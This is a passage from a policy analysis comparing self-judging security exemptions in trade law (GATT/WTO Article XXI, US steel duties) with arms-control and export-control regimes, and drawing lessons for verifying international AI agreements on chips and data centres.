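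The first dispute over the exemption came in 1949, when Czechoslovakia, a founding member of GATT, complained that American export controls were discriminatory. The United States had begun to restrict exports to eastern Europe that it allowed to countries in the Marshall Plan, its aid programme. The American delegates answered that the security controls covered a narrow group of goods with military uses, and they cited paragraph (a) of the exemption in refusing to name the most strategic ones. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* recounts that the head of the Czechoslovak delegation objected that on such a definition "practically everything may be a possible element of war". In June the members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with India, Lebanon and Syria abstaining. The British delegate sided with the United States because he thought every country must have the final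 say on its own security, but he warned members against steps that might undermine the agreement.

Sherman Unger, the US Commerce Department's general counsel, described the early controls differently in a 1983 memorandum, which Senator D'Amato (1995) reprinted in *National Security Provisions of the GATT Treaty as Applied to Economic Embargoes*. Unger recalled that in GATT's first years the Western embargoes, whose targets included Czechoslovakia, covered common industrial raw materials as well as strategic goods, because the aim was to slow the growth of economies that could support an army. If Unger was right, 17 governments had accepted the American account without seeing the list that might have contradicted it.

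In 1961, when Portugal was applying to join GATT, Ghana defended its ban on Portuguese goods. Its delegate said that the conflict in Angola, then a Portuguese colony, was a constant threat to peace in Africa, and argued that a potential danger was enough to justify the ban. The chairman noted the statement and nobody replied. In 1970 Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, gave a similar justification for the Arab boycott of Israel, which extended to foreign firms with Israeli ties. Several members agreed that the matter was political and not commercial.

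The Falklands War led to the only guidance on the exemption that GATT members adopted. After Argentina invaded the islands in April 1982, the European Economic Community, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina and denied that they had to justify doing so. Argentina answered that a government invoking Article XXI had to state its security reasons, and that members had to notify, discuss and justify every trade restriction. The Community lifted its ban in June, after the fighting ended, but Argentina kept pressing for a rule.

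On 30 November 1982 GATT members adopted a Decision Concerning Article XXI. It asked governments to keep one another informed of security measures as fully as possible, and confirmed that members hurt by such a measure kept their full rights under GATT. The day before, ministers had promised not to restrict trade for non-economic reasons in ways "not consistent with the General Agreement", but they did not say who would decide whether a restriction was consistent.

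In May 1985, the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice ruled on the embargo under a different treaty, but in GATT the United States accepted a panel only on terms that barred it from examining whether the use of the security exemption was valid or what had motivated it. The panellists reported in October 1986 that they could not find the United States either in compliance with its obligations or in breach of them. They also saw no use in letting Nicaragua retaliate, since the embargo had already stopped trade in both directions. GATT never adopted the report, and the United States kept the embargo until 1990, after the Sandinista government had lost an election.

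Argentina and Nicaragua tried to change the exemption during the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. In 1988 Argentina complained of a "legal gap" that let a government invoking the exemption interpret it without limit. Nicaragua wanted the United Nations or another suitable body to consider an alleged emergency first. The other negotiators rejected the proposals and kept the 1947 text. Mendenhall (2012), in *The Evolution of the Essential Security Exception*, recalls that for many years trade negotiators did their best to avoid discussing the subject openly.

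The last big episode of the period began in March 1996 with the Helms-Burton Act, an American law on Cuba. It let Americans whose property Cuba had confiscated sue foreign companies using it, and it barred those companies' executives from the United States. The European Communities obtained a WTO panel that November but suspended the case the following April, after the United States agreed to keep the lawsuits on hold and to seek changes in the law. The deal protected European companies without a ruling, but only while American presidents kept suspending the lawsuits. They did so every six months for more than twenty years, until the Trump administration allowed the lawsuits in May 2019.

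### Swedish shoes

In November 1975 Sweden imposed quotas on imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. Its government said the decline of the Swedish footwear industry had become a critical threat to the country's emergency planning, because a neutral country had to be able to make basic necessities in wartime. It said the quotas conformed to the "spirit" of Article XXI but did not directly claim the exemption.

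Many delegates in the GATT Council doubted that the agreement allowed the quotas. Voon reports that they pointed out that Sweden had supplied no detailed economic justification and had acted when unemployment was high in their own countries. Many reserved their legal rights and took note of Sweden's offer to consult, but nobody asked for a panel. Sweden ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes as of 1 July 1977.

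This looks like an example of the "techniques of the diplomat". The criticism was public and specific, it gave the Swedish government time, and nobody had to declare Sweden in breach. The process took 20 months. Rubber boots had the best claim to military use, so the restrictions Sweden dropped were the ones hardest to defend as security measures.

The episode proves less than it seems to, because the published record does not explain why Sweden changed its mind. Its shoemakers may have recovered or closed. Sweden was also easy to persuade, because it depended on exports, its critics were its customers, and both the quotas and the reason for them were public. Even so, foreign shoemakers had lost 20 months of sales, and the record mentions no compensation.

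### Was it restraint?

Unger's memorandum is good evidence that at least some officials held back for the reasons that defenders of restraint give. He thought a GATT challenge to American security controls was unlikely to succeed, but he still advised the government to avoid measures that would "debase the national security standard" and invite other countries to take similar measures against American exports. D'Amato, however, offered the memorandum to the Senate as assurance that Congress could safely penalise foreign companies dealing with Iran's oil industry.

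American law offers a better test than the GATT count, because its record includes refusals. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports after the Commerce Department has investigated whether they threaten national security, and an industry that wants protection can ask for an investigation. The Cato Institute counted 31 investigations up to 2019, and the department found no threat in 16 of them. Until 2018, every trade restriction under the law concerned oil. Officials had many opportunities to call a struggling industry vital to defence and usually did not, although they may have been thinking of American consumers rather than GATT.

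The count also stayed low because most of the countries that Western governments wanted to cut off were outside GATT, so cutting off trade with them required no exemption. The Soviet Union never joined, and the People's Republic of China joined the WTO only in 2001. Unger observed that most of the destinations under American security controls were communist countries outside the agreement, and that Washington rarely refused licences for friendly countries. Two of the largest oil exporters also joined late, Venezuela entering GATT in 1990 and Saudi Arabia the WTO in 2005.

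Governments often restricted trade with other GATT members without invoking the security exemption. In 1951 the other members let the United States and Czechoslovakia suspend their obligations towards each other, so the United States no longer needed Article XXI for that purpose. After Poland imposed martial law, President Reagan withdrew its normal tariff treatment in October 1982, citing Poland's failure to import as much as it had promised when it joined. In 1983 he cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by about 90 per cent. The United States declined to invoke any exemption for that cut or to defend it in GATT terms. A panel ruled against it in 1984 and the members adopted the report, but Nicaragua did not get its quota back. All three cases were part of disputes about security, but none appears in a count of invocations.

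Industries that wanted protection could also press for safeguards, or for "voluntary" limits that the exporting country agreed to under pressure, such as Japan's limit on car shipments to the United States from 1981. The legality of these deals was doubtful, but exporting countries that had agreed to them seldom complained. A government that could get a voluntary limit had little reason to justify import restrictions on national security grounds.

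Some security measures divided close allies but never came before GATT. In June 1982 Reagan extended American export controls to foreign subsidiaries and licensees supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered one of them, Dresser France, to ship its compressors anyway. European governments protested to Washington, and Reagan dropped the sanctions in November. Unger thought the wording of Article XXI relieved governments of any duty to notify such measures, and he gave this as one reason official interpretations were so scarce.

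There was also little point in complaining under GATT. It worked by consensus, so the accused government could block a panel, narrow its terms as the United States did in 1985, or prevent the adoption of its report. The WTO reversed this rule in 1995. Since then, a panel goes ahead unless every member objects, and members adopt its report unless they all object or a party appeals.

The change splits the quiet period in two. From 1995 to 2016, hardly any governments invoked the exemption, and one that did could expect a panel. The threat of review was present throughout those 21 years, although they are often counted as evidence for norms. Voon attributes the absence of rulings to "perhaps" a combination of restraint and fortunate circumstances, and the record does not support a much more precise explanation.

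### How restraint gave way

Van den Bossche and Akpofure date the end of restraint to 14 September 2016, when Ukraine requested consultations with Russia over the transit restrictions. They list seven security cases, all from the next three years, counting the complaints about American metals duties as one.

Some of these claims would probably have arisen however strong the norm of restraint was. Russia and Ukraine were in an armed conflict, and Saudi Arabia and its partners had cut off Qatar. Ukraine joined the WTO in 2008 and Russia in 2012, so their dispute could not have reached a trade tribunal in the years that supporters of restraint admire. The claims that followed Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 would probably have arisen anyway too. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others withdrew normal trade treatment from Russia or prepared to, citing their essential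 security interests. More governments were invoking the exemption, but the war was clearly not a pretext.

The American duties on steel and aluminium are the clearer example of a norm failing. They covered imports worth an estimated 44.9 billion dollars, much of them from military allies. The Cato Institute notes that the defence secretary, James Mattis, believed about 3 per cent of domestic production could meet the armed forces' needs, and worried about the effect on allies. President Trump also defended the duties as a way to protect jobs, fight unfair trade and bring other governments to the negotiating table. The norm had depended on officials turning down requests for such duties, but now the president wanted them.

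In 2001, under George W. Bush, the Commerce Department investigated imports of iron ore and semi-finished steel under Section 232 and found no threat to national security. Bush then protected steelmakers in March 2002 with safeguard tariffs of up to 30 per cent. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and with the European Union ready to retaliate, Bush lifted them within a month. Formal review had worked, but it also showed later administrations that the WTO could rule against a safeguard. WTO rules had meanwhile banned voluntary export limits. With these alternatives restricted, an exemption that Washington considered beyond review became more attractive. Nobody has shown that this reasoning drove the 2018 decision to invoke the exemption.

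The rest of the membership reacted much as the theory of restraint predicts. Nine governments filed complaints about the metals duties. Several imposed retaliatory duties on American goods without waiting for a panel, arguing that the American measures were really safeguards. The United States then filed six complaints against the retaliation. The pressure worked for Canada and Mexico. In May 2019, less than a year after the duties began to apply to them, the United States lifted the duties on their metals, the two countries lifted their retaliation, and all three governments dropped their cases. The United States also needed both countries' approval for a new North American trade agreement.

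Japan and South Korea also settled a security dispute, over materials for making chips. In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that Korean manufacturers used in semiconductors and displays. It cited weaknesses in Korea's export controls, while Korea suspected a reprisal for court rulings on wartime forced labour. Korea obtained a panel a year later, but nobody was ever appointed to it. In March 2023 Japan agreed to lift the restrictions and Korea withdrew its complaint. The panel may have given Korea something to concede in return, but the main reason for the settlement was that relations between the two governments had improved.

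### What became of the rulings

Under WTO rules, a panel should report within nine months of its creation. Every panel on the security exemption took much longer. The table shows the total time from the first formal request for consultations to the published report.

| Dispute | Time to the report | Who won on the exemption | What became of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit | 31 months | Russia | Members adopted it in April 2019 |
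| Saudi Arabia, piracy of Qatari broadcasts | 20 months | Saudi Arabia on one measure, Qatar on the other | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void in July 2020; the two governments ended the case in April 2022 |
| United States, steel and aluminium (four reports) | 52 to 56 months | China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |
| United States, marking of Hong Kong goods | 26 months | Hong Kong | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |

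WTO members have adopted only one report on the security exemption, in a case that Russia won, so no WTO ruling against a government's use of the exemption has ever become binding.

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. The United States had been blocking new appointments for more than two years when the terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019. The remaining member left a year later. Kanth (2024) reports that in November 2024 the United States again blocked Colombia's proposal, made on behalf of 130 countries, to fill the seats. Some WTO members, including the European Union and China but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead.

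No losing government is known to have dropped a measure because of a ruling. The dispute between Saudi Arabia and Qatar ended through regional diplomacy in January 2021. The United States kept its duties on the four winning complainants and struck separate deals with the European Union, Japan and Britain that replaced the duties with quotas. ThePrint concluded in December 2024 that the rulings on the metals duties had no effect because the appeals system was broken.

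Governments that retaliated on their own also lost before the panels. In August 2023 a panel found that China's retaliatory duties broke WTO rules. China had called the American duties safeguards, which would have allowed it to respond quickly, but the panel held that the United States had imposed them under the security exemption, so the safeguard rules did not apply. A later panel ruled against Turkey in a similar case. China and Turkey both appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. Panels had now ruled against the original duties and two sets of countermeasures, but no government had to withdraw anything. The rulings also showed that a government can avoid the quick rebalancing allowed against safeguards by calling its measure a security measure. An AI agreement with a right to rebalance would have to rule this out.

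Any effect the rulings had on governments outside these cases is hard to find. China asked for consultations over American controls on chip exports in December 2022, the same month the steel and Hong Kong panels reported. The United States answered that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement, and the complaint does not appear to have led to a panel.

### Washington tries to close the question

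American officials objected to the substance of the rulings as well as to the panels' authority. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says* quotes Ambassador María Pagán's complaint that a government might have to wait "until after irreparable damage is done" before it could protect itself. She has a point about deterrence, because a country that restricts exports to prevent a war will have trouble showing that it acted during a war.

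On 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the United States proposed that a panel should only record that a member had invoked the exemption. Under the proposal's compensation terms, which IELP Blog reproduces, the injured member would promise not to challenge the invocation, and the invoking member would promise not to contest the non-violation claim, provided that the injured member had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would then set the amount of compensation, and the injured member could raise tariffs to match.

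This offer was the most generous the United States had made, because it removed the hardest parts of a non-violation claim. It would have given Norway or Switzerland a payment for its steel losses instead of a ruling that the United States ignored. The blogger, who had long argued for immediate rebalancing, welcomed much of the proposal but asked whether Washington was ready for all the arbitrations it would face. He also doubted that the next administration would take it up.

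The next administration used the exemption more widely than any before it. On 2 April 2025 President Trump declared America's trade deficits a national emergency and announced duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country. Duties of 25 per cent on cars, under Section 232, took effect the next day. That month India and other WTO members requested consultations under the organization's safeguard rules about the renewed steel and aluminium duties. The United States replied that the duties were security measures, so there was nothing to discuss under those rules. The Commerce Department opened about a dozen new Section 232 investigations that year, including one into semiconductors.

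In December 2025, the United States' *On WTO Reform* (2025) asked members to adopt a shared understanding of the exemption that would prevent any "second-guessing". The American paper of March 2026, published just before the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, kept the part of the 2024 proposal that would stop panels from ruling on the exemption but left out the arbitration scheme.

Both papers also criticise another form of self-judgment, the rule that lets any WTO member declare itself a developing country and claim longer deadlines and lighter obligations. The United States says this practice has "severely damaged" the organisation's ability to negotiate, because rich exporters claim privileges meant for poor countries. It wants objective criteria instead. Some members had already compared the practice to the self-judging security exemption. In a footnote to the December paper,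 the United States replies that development can be measured, while a country's security interests are "subjective assessments" that only its own government can make.

The distinction holds for the importance of an interest, which no statistic can settle, but not for the circumstances listed in Article XXI. Outsiders can check whether two countries are at war, or whether a shipment is going to an army, at least as easily as they can check whether a country is developed. Yet the March paper would leave those circumstances to the invoking government too. The problems the United States describes when governments classify themselves could therefore arise under its own proposal.

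Ministers left Yaoundé at the end of March without adopting it. Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026) says the conference produced little beyond a draft statement on reform, and no decision on the exemption appears to have followed by early October. Opposition continued over the summer. *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), from South Centre, a Geneva organisation of developing countries, argues that a fully self-judging exemption would be a "zone of immunity" for members powerful enough to use it. Every member would formally have the same right, but a small country that declared its food imports a security threat would face the retaliation that Sweden's partners only hinted at.

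### Comparing the two periods

Comparing the years before and after 2017 cannot show whether norms or tribunals worked better, because governments did not switch from one to the other that year. The metals duties came 13 months before the first ruling on Article XXI, so the ruling cannot have provoked them. Effective review then lasted only from April to December 2019, when the Appellate Body stopped working. A supporter of tribunals can fairly say that nobody has yet tried binding review of the exemption for long enough to judge it.

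The Section 232 record permits a slightly finer comparison, because it follows one government under one law.

| Period | Could a WTO member get a ruling on the exemption? | Section 232 investigations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 to 1994 | Only with American consent | 24 | Three every four years |
| 1995 to 2016 | Yes | 2 | One every eleven years |
| 2017 to early 2019 | Yes | 5 | More than two a year |

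The drop after 1994 could mean that the new disputes system made American officials more careful, but the end of the Cold War could also explain it. Investigations under a domestic law are, in any case, only a rough measure of how eager a government is to use an international exemption. The jump in 2017 is harder for supporters of review to explain, since the threat of a ruling was the same as the year before. That threat evidently did not deter a president who thought the WTO had no say in the matter and who could stop an adverse ruling from taking effect.

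Defenders of restraint have a similar difficulty. In 2018 the norm constrained the United States no more than the tribunal did, and retaliation by several of the country's largest trading partners did not restore it. The United States later lifted the duties on Canada and Mexico, but imposed new ones on both in 2025.

A country's size seems to matter more than whether it faces norms or formal review. Sweden in 1975 and the United States in 2018 made almost the same argument, that a country must keep enough of an industry alive to supply itself in an emergency. After some criticism in a committee, Sweden gave up most of its quotas within 20 months. The United States faced the same criticism, as well as retaliation and four losses before a panel, but doubled its duties to 50 per cent in June 2025.

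## What happened in arms and export-control agreements without an enforcement body

Arms-control treaties and export-control groups deal directly with security, unlike Sweden's import restrictions on boots and the American ones on steel, which were only loosely connected to it. None of these treaties or groups has a court that can make a government disarm or turn down a sale. Some send inspectors, while others only hold meetings. Serious cases can go to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

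### Leaving instead of claiming an exemption

Arms-control treaties let a member withdraw but rarely let it suspend one duty and keep the rest. The treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons each allow a member to withdraw on about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The withdrawing government alone makes that judgment. But it must announce its withdrawal and describe the events, and it gives up the treaty's benefits along with its duties, so A's two-line letter about 4,000 chips would not be enough.

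North Korea invoked the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. No member appears to have left the biological or chemical weapons conventions, but this is weak evidence that the norm works. A government that wants such weapons does better to stay in and hide them, because its rivals go on disarming and nobody has a reason to look.

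### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts three full-time staff in its support unit. Since 1987, members have been expected to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but in most years fewer than half have done so. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where Russia now holds the veto that the Soviet Union had.

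The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 to 1991 it also ran Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories under civilian cover. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The programme's full extent became known only through two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

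The norm did have some effect. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and no government today admits to having any. Soviet officials had to fund cover stories, and they could not openly threaten anyone with weapons they denied having. No one can tell how many governments abstained because of the norm rather than because germs are hard to aim and can infect the army that uses them.

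Secrecy made the Soviet side suspicious too. Alibek later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. The visitors had no authority to judge compliance, but the tour corrected a belief that had helped to justify the Soviet effort.

Experts began studying possible inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, and negotiators later drafted a protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001. Ambassador Mahley, the American representative, said the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried about companies' trade secrets. It is hard to meet both objections, because more intrusive inspections would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets.

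### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and routinely visit declared sites. Any member can also request a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members).

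*Managed access*, a set of rules for letting inspectors in while hiding what they do not need to see, made this right acceptable to governments with secrets. Hosts may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever they hid is unrelated to chemical weapons.

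The hosts may also ask inspectors to pick some rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. Suppose that a plant has 100 rooms, that banned work is going on in five, and that inspectors open 20 of their own choosing. The chance that they enter at least one of the five is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68 per cent.

The hosts still run a large risk of discovery even though they have kept four-fifths of the rooms closed. If the banned work fits into a single room, that risk falls to 20 per cent.

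Congress wanted more protection than the Chemical Weapons Convention gives. Under a 1998 law in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention has no matching exemption, so a president who refused a challenge inspection would violate it. Other members could protest and vote, but they could not force the United States to admit the inspectors. The law also requires officials to obtain a criminal search warrant, by showing a judge probable cause, for any challenge inspection conducted without consent.

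The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection since 1997, or the separate type of investigation that the convention provides for alleged use. Members had instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW's staff cannot "initiate any investigation" themselves, as OPCW (2025) reminded members that October. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) mentions a milder step, a joint request for clarification that France joined in March 2026.

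Governments have understandable reasons not to request challenge inspections. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, an inspection that finds nothing can clear a guilty government, and the accused may respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. This restraint protects suspects. It also makes the American law look harmless, because no president has had occasion to use it against a challenge inspection.

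Inspectors can detect some violations even when a government lies to them, as they did in Syria. President Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of Western military strikes, and surrendered the arsenal he declared. AP (2026) reported that his government declared 26 sites and that the OPCW suspects about 100 more. Investigators concluded that the government had concealed parts of its programme and repeatedly obstructed inspections, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). They also found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty largely symbolic.

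After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities cooperated and opened the sites. OPCW (2026) reported that its staff had visited 20 locations since March 2025, and that Syrian officials handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents in January 2026. In May the OPCW announced that dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets had been found, and in July its council gave Syria its vote back. The inspectors' earlier doubts about Syria's declaration were evidently right, but finding the munitions took more than a decade and required a change of government.

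### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret programme in Iraq, the agency drew up a model *Additional Protocol*, which gives it more information and access to more places. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the United States, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, to accept inspections, but the country signed a version of the protocol in 1998 with a national security exclusion.

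The national security exclusion in the US Additional Protocol applies wherever the protocol would give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", as quoted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The State Department told the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that the United States has "sole discretion" over the exclusion's use. A separate clause lets the United States use managed access to protect such activities, a right that countries without nuclear weapons do not have. The exclusion is almost entirely self-judging, and the IAEA knew this when it signed.

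The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019) requires officials to use managed access as far as possible during a visit and to apply the exclusion only where managed access would not be enough. This is a sensible order, and an AI agreement could copy it. However, the same procedure requires officials who lack the information to decide about a facility to exclude it until they get that information. They may also exclude a civilian site because it is near a military one.

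There appears to be no public count of how often American officials have used the exclusion. Under another part of the U.S. Code, the president must give Congress reasons for each site he adds to or removes from the American declaration, and must certify that inspectors will learn nothing sensitive there. Congress therefore guards against revealing too much, but this reporting does not cover sites that are never declared.

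The United States had no obligation to make its offer to the agency, and the offer served a purpose, so it would be unfair to call this abuse. Germany and Japan had feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and Washington's promise in 1967 to open its own civilian plants helped bring them into the treaty. Powell credited the American signature on the protocol with similar influence, and 61 states had signed protocols by March 2002. A powerful government can thus support a norm by voluntarily accepting part of it. *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a paper from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear threats, points out that the American version serves only to help the agency develop techniques for use elsewhere, not to catch American violations.

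In 2006, Congress barred the International Atomic Energy Agency from taking environmental samples in the United States unless the president finds them necessary for detecting secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Under the law, "setting a good example" does not make a sample necessary.

### Clubs of exporters

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which had no court either. One member could block another's request for an exception. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the machines' controllers. A trading-company employee reported the sale, and Congress later imposed trade sanctions on both firms.

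Governments set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 as a looser successor to CoCom, to coordinate exports of conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree by consensus on which items to control and tell one another about sales and refusals. Each government decides alone whether to grant a licence. A government that approves a sale another has refused is supposed to tell the others within about 60 days, by which time the goods may have left. The members also say that their controls should not hinder genuine civilian trade, but no body checks this.

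Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia, since invading Ukraine, has used its membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement to impede updates to the export-control lists. The other members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement works by consensus and has no expulsion procedure. They have had to coordinate new controls outside the group, and some critics think Russia stays mainly to learn what the others are worried about.

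The Nuclear Suppliers Group has stronger norms. It was formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agree not to undercut one another, so a government should consult any member that has refused a sale before approving that sale itself. In 1992 they agreed to supply a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if it accepts IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities. India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, did not qualify.

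Members first tested the rule through its safety exemption, which let a supplier ignore the inspection condition if a reactor needed the goods to run safely. In 2001 Russia cited this exemption when it shipped fuel to India's Tarapur plant, although nearly all the other members had told it that the sale did not qualify. Russia faced no formal penalty.

In 2005 the United States agreed to open civilian nuclear trade with India, then asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. Several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted and wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another bomb. After heavy American lobbying, the 45 members approved the exemption by consensus on 6 September 2008, without that condition. India repeated its voluntary promise not to test and agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection.

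Supporters could say that more reactors came under inspection and that India had not spread nuclear technology to others. The members also changed their rule openly, which is better than Russia's treatment of the safety clause. But no general test decided who qualified. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China then built two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. The smaller members could have blocked the American request under the consensus rule, but they gave way.

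### How norms fail when no body can check

In both the Soviet and Syrian cases, the danger is that governments hide their most serious breaches best. Other members then overestimate how well the norm is working, and those that keep their promises may be at a disadvantage for years. This matters more for pathogens or frontier models than for ordinary goods such as shoes, because other members may not discover a breach until the pathogen or model is used.

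A slower danger is that governments stretch what counts as security. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes, and each member decides what that includes. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax. The government said it was studying threats so that it could defend against them. That may be true, but a rival could do the same work for offensive purposes and give the same explanation. Officials also stretch the term, less visibly, when they exclude every facility they are unsure about, since nobody outside has to agree.

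Powerful members also get different rules. The five recognised nuclear powers can keep inspectors out of military sites, and India obtained an exemption because the United States wanted it to have one. Smaller governments may accept unequal terms to get an agreement, but they are less likely to accept it when powerful members later urge them to show restraint.

Governments may also never agree on what happened. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention met and reached no common conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. Russia had offered little evidence, and most governments did not take the allegation seriously. But nobody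 could settle the question without inspectors whom both sides accepted, and a government can keep repeating a false accusation for as long as it is useful when no such inspectors exist.

### Finding facts without giving a verdict

In arms control, establishing what happened and ruling on it are usually separate jobs. Much of the argument about tribunals is based on the assumption that the same body must do both.

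| Agreement | Who establishes the facts | Who decides whether there was a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members, from one another's reports; the Security Council if it agrees to investigate | Each member for itself |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW inspectors and investigators | Member governments, by vote |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors | The agency's board, which can refer the case to the Security Council |
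| New START, on American and Russian missiles | Each side's inspectors and satellites | Each side for itself, after talks in a joint commission |
| Wassenaar Arrangement and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Members, by exchanging information | Each member for itself |

Governments have fought hard over findings of fact, which suggests that such findings have some force even without a verdict. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. The staff's findings led to the suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021.

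Ukraine has had less help. In 2024 the OPCW said the allegations of Russian chemical attacks were insufficiently substantiated. Its laboratories later found riot-control agent in samples from the front, but its reports did not identify who had used it. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed an offer of OPCW expertise to help Ukrainian investigators identify the perpetrators.

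The nuclear agency's work on Iran had mixed results. An exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian sites in 2002, inspectors confirmed violations, and UN sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Their reports made clear that the United States had stopped meeting its commitments first, but did not prevent it from leaving.

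New START, the 2011 treaty between the United States and Russia, had mutual inspections but no outside body to rule on disputes. The inspections worked for about nine years, until the pandemic interrupted them. Russia then refused to resume them and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but Wasil and colleagues note that each then had more trouble confirming the other's compliance. Inspections made cooperation between the two countries more reliable, but they did not continue once that cooperation broke down.

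The repeated game between A and B gives a rough idea of how much inspectors could add. Suppose they raise the chance that B notices abuse from a quarter to 60 per cent and cut the chance that it wrongly suspects an honest A from one in eight to one in twenty. The weight that A must put on next year's earnings falls from 1 to

1 / (1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

If A's weight is 0.76, as in the earlier example, A would now hold back. But if B's retaliation lowers A's payoff by only 0.5 a year instead of 2, the threshold is about 0.92 and A would still cheat, and inspectors cannot increase B's ability to retaliate.

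### What inspectors could see in a data centre

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate which AI agreements governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
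| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and answering AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A and B's problem is the condition on sharing chips. A can check that the chips arrived more easily than that nobody will use them against it. Harack and colleagues think better tools would help only marginally here, because the risk of later misuse remains.

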